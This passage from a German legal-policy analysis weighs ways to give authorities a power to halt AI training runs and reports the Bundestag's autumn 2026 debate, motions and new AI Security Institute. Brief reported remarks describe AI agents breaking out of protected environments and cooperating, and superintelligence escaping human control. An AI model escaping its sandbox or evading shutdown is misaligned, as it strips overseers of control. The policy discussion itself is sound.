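Some would leave the emergency articles as they are and write a specific statute for each kind of danger. The main argument for this comes from Kaiser's restriction model, in which a closed list of emergencies stops the executive from declaring one whenever ordinary law is inconvenient. Claudia Plattner, the president of the BSI, is not part of that constitutional debate, but her proposals fit this approach. In dts Nachrichtenagentur's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit* (2026), she calls for regulation that goes beyond voluntary commitments and starts with technical questions about what kind of AI is involved, who owns it, who gave it its task and what it may do. She also wants a body to check compliance. The weakness of legislating by sector is that parliament usually notices a gap only after an accident.

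Böckenförde wanted a new constitutional category for the unforeseen emergency. He argued that governments will act in an extreme case even if the Basic Law is silent, either by improvising justifications such as section 34 or by making changes to ordinary law that outlast the crisis. In his view, an explicit emergency power, limited to temporary measures and under parliamentary control, would keep the exception separate from the normal legal order. His opponents can point to Article 48, which also began as a power for temporary measures. In March 2020, Wolfgang Schäuble, the president of the Bundestag, suggested a more modest amendment that would let a small emergency parliament act in a pandemic. The parliamentary groups preferred to lower the quorum.

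Supporters of a federal cyber competence have a narrower aim. Faeser, the former interior minister, pointed to attacks that cross Land borders, while the detectives' association BDK wants legal certainty for the BKA's new powers. An amendment would settle that dispute in Case C but do little in Case A, because a competence for cyber defence would not cover a model that helps to design a biological virus. Parliament would still have to pass a statute that used the new competence.

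Parliament can amend the Basic Law quickly if it has the votes. In March 2025 the outgoing Bundestag relaxed the constitutional limits on borrowing. The bill was dated 10 March, the Bundestag passed it on 18 March, the Bundesrat agreed on 21 March and the change took effect on 25 March. The parties hurried because they expected to lack a two-thirds majority in the new Bundestag, which would now have to vote on any AI amendment.

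The sector statute is a better way to halt a training run than a new emergency category. What is missing is a provision that authorises the order, and the Federation can probably pass one under its existing power over economic matters. That takes only a simple majority, while a new emergency category would require a larger one, which the coalition lacks.

### The debate of autumn 2026

German politicians began discussing the subject seriously after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. The following Monday, the National Security Council, which Chancellor Merz chairs, discussed the security aspects of AI, according to the Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Digitalminister Wildberger fordert Regulierung für KI*.

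Konstantin von Notz, deputy leader of the Greens' parliamentary group, went furthest. In a guest article for T-Online, he and his office manager, Jörn Pohl, wrote that a moratorium on new AI applications was almost unavoidable. They wanted international minimum rules as quickly as possible, a body to monitor them and closer supervision of AI laboratories, and considered the United Nations the only organisation able to coordinate this. A German moratorium on applications would conflict directly with the AI Act. A moratorium on training would have a better chance under EU law, but von Notz and Pohl did not specify what legal form a moratorium should take.

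Karl Lauterbach, a Social Democrat who chairs the Bundestag's research committee, does not think self-regulation will be enough, Deutschlandfunk (2026) reported on 16 September. In a debate nine days later, he called for slower development of new models because he expected AI to be doing most AI development itself within two years at the latest, according to WNOZ's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag*. He also urged Germany to catch up in building its own AI to avoid a "brutal" dependence on others. The two demands are compatible if everyone slows down, which is one reason so many speakers preferred international rules.

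The government took the same position. On 15 September a spokesman called for solutions within the G7, according to Deutschlandfunk (2026). The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, proposed a global supervisory authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and told the Süddeutsche Zeitung that only an agreement between the United States and China could solve the problem. He also conceded that people do not yet have the technical means to control AI agents that break out of a protected environment and start to cooperate. He may be right about the need for a US-Chinese agreement, but it would not give a German official power over the data centre in Case A, so parliament would still have to enact that power.

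The Greens requested the debate of 25 September as a topical hour (Aktuelle Stunde), a format in which the Bundestag does not vote. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026) confirms the date. The Greens' party leader, Franziska Brantner, called for liability rules and for supervisors who could deal with the companies as equals. Thomas Jarzombek, a Christian Democrat and junior minister for digital affairs, wanted easier conditions for AI start-ups and global safety standards. Tobias Ebenberger of the AfD said nobody could want a superintelligence that had escaped human control. In the reported speeches, nobody proposed a specific power to stop a developer.

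Jarzombek pointed instead to Germany's new AI Security Institute. The government formally decided to set it up on 8 June 2026, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), which describes its scope as unsettled. The institute began work in Berlin at the end of August (dpa-AFX, *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, 2026). The digital and interior ministries run it jointly, and in late September they had not yet chosen a director. Its staff are to analyse models and advise the government. Jarzombek does not want it to be a classic public authority and spoke of a team that can also help and fend off attacks.

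The institute could give the Cologne office the expertise it lacks, and a court would take the institute's test results seriously. But the institute cannot order anyone to stop. Pralle and colleagues also argue for organising it as a GmbH, a private limited company, which would allow more flexible pay. That might attract better engineers, but a GmbH could issue binding orders only if a statute gave it public powers. Parliament would do better to leave the orders to an existing authority and require that authority to consult the institute.

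The Greens set out their demands in a motion in late October, according to the Bundestag's *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI* (2026). The Bundestag first debated it on 13 November and referred it to its committees, with the digital committee in charge, according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026). The Greens want more staff and money for the BSI, an independent testing role for the institute, mandatory investigation of serious incidents, and liability for providers and their managers. They also want binding safety requirements for autonomous systems and for systems that develop themselves or other AI, and as part of this they want the government to examine how to interrupt such systems in an emergency and shut them down safely.

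That last request is the closest the Bundestag has come to discussing a halt power, but it concerns engineering. A reliable off switch would make a halt order easier to carry out and harder to challenge as disproportionate, but it would not settle who may order its use, on what evidence and for how long. Because the motion is not a bill, adopting it would only make a political request to the government and would create no power over companies.

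No vote by the digital committee on the motion has been reported so far. An earlier motion gives a rough idea of how fast the committee works. On 17 March, *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (Lemke, Bünger and colleagues, 2026) put forward the Left party's demands on the social risks of AI, and the same committee presented its recommendation twelve weeks later, on 10 June. At that speed the Greens could expect a recommendation in late January 2027. The AfD has also announced a motion on protecting IT systems and strengthening national crisis preparedness, which the Bundestag put on its agenda for 9 December (Bundestag, *Besserer Schutz von informationstechnischen Systemen vor Angriffen*, 2026).
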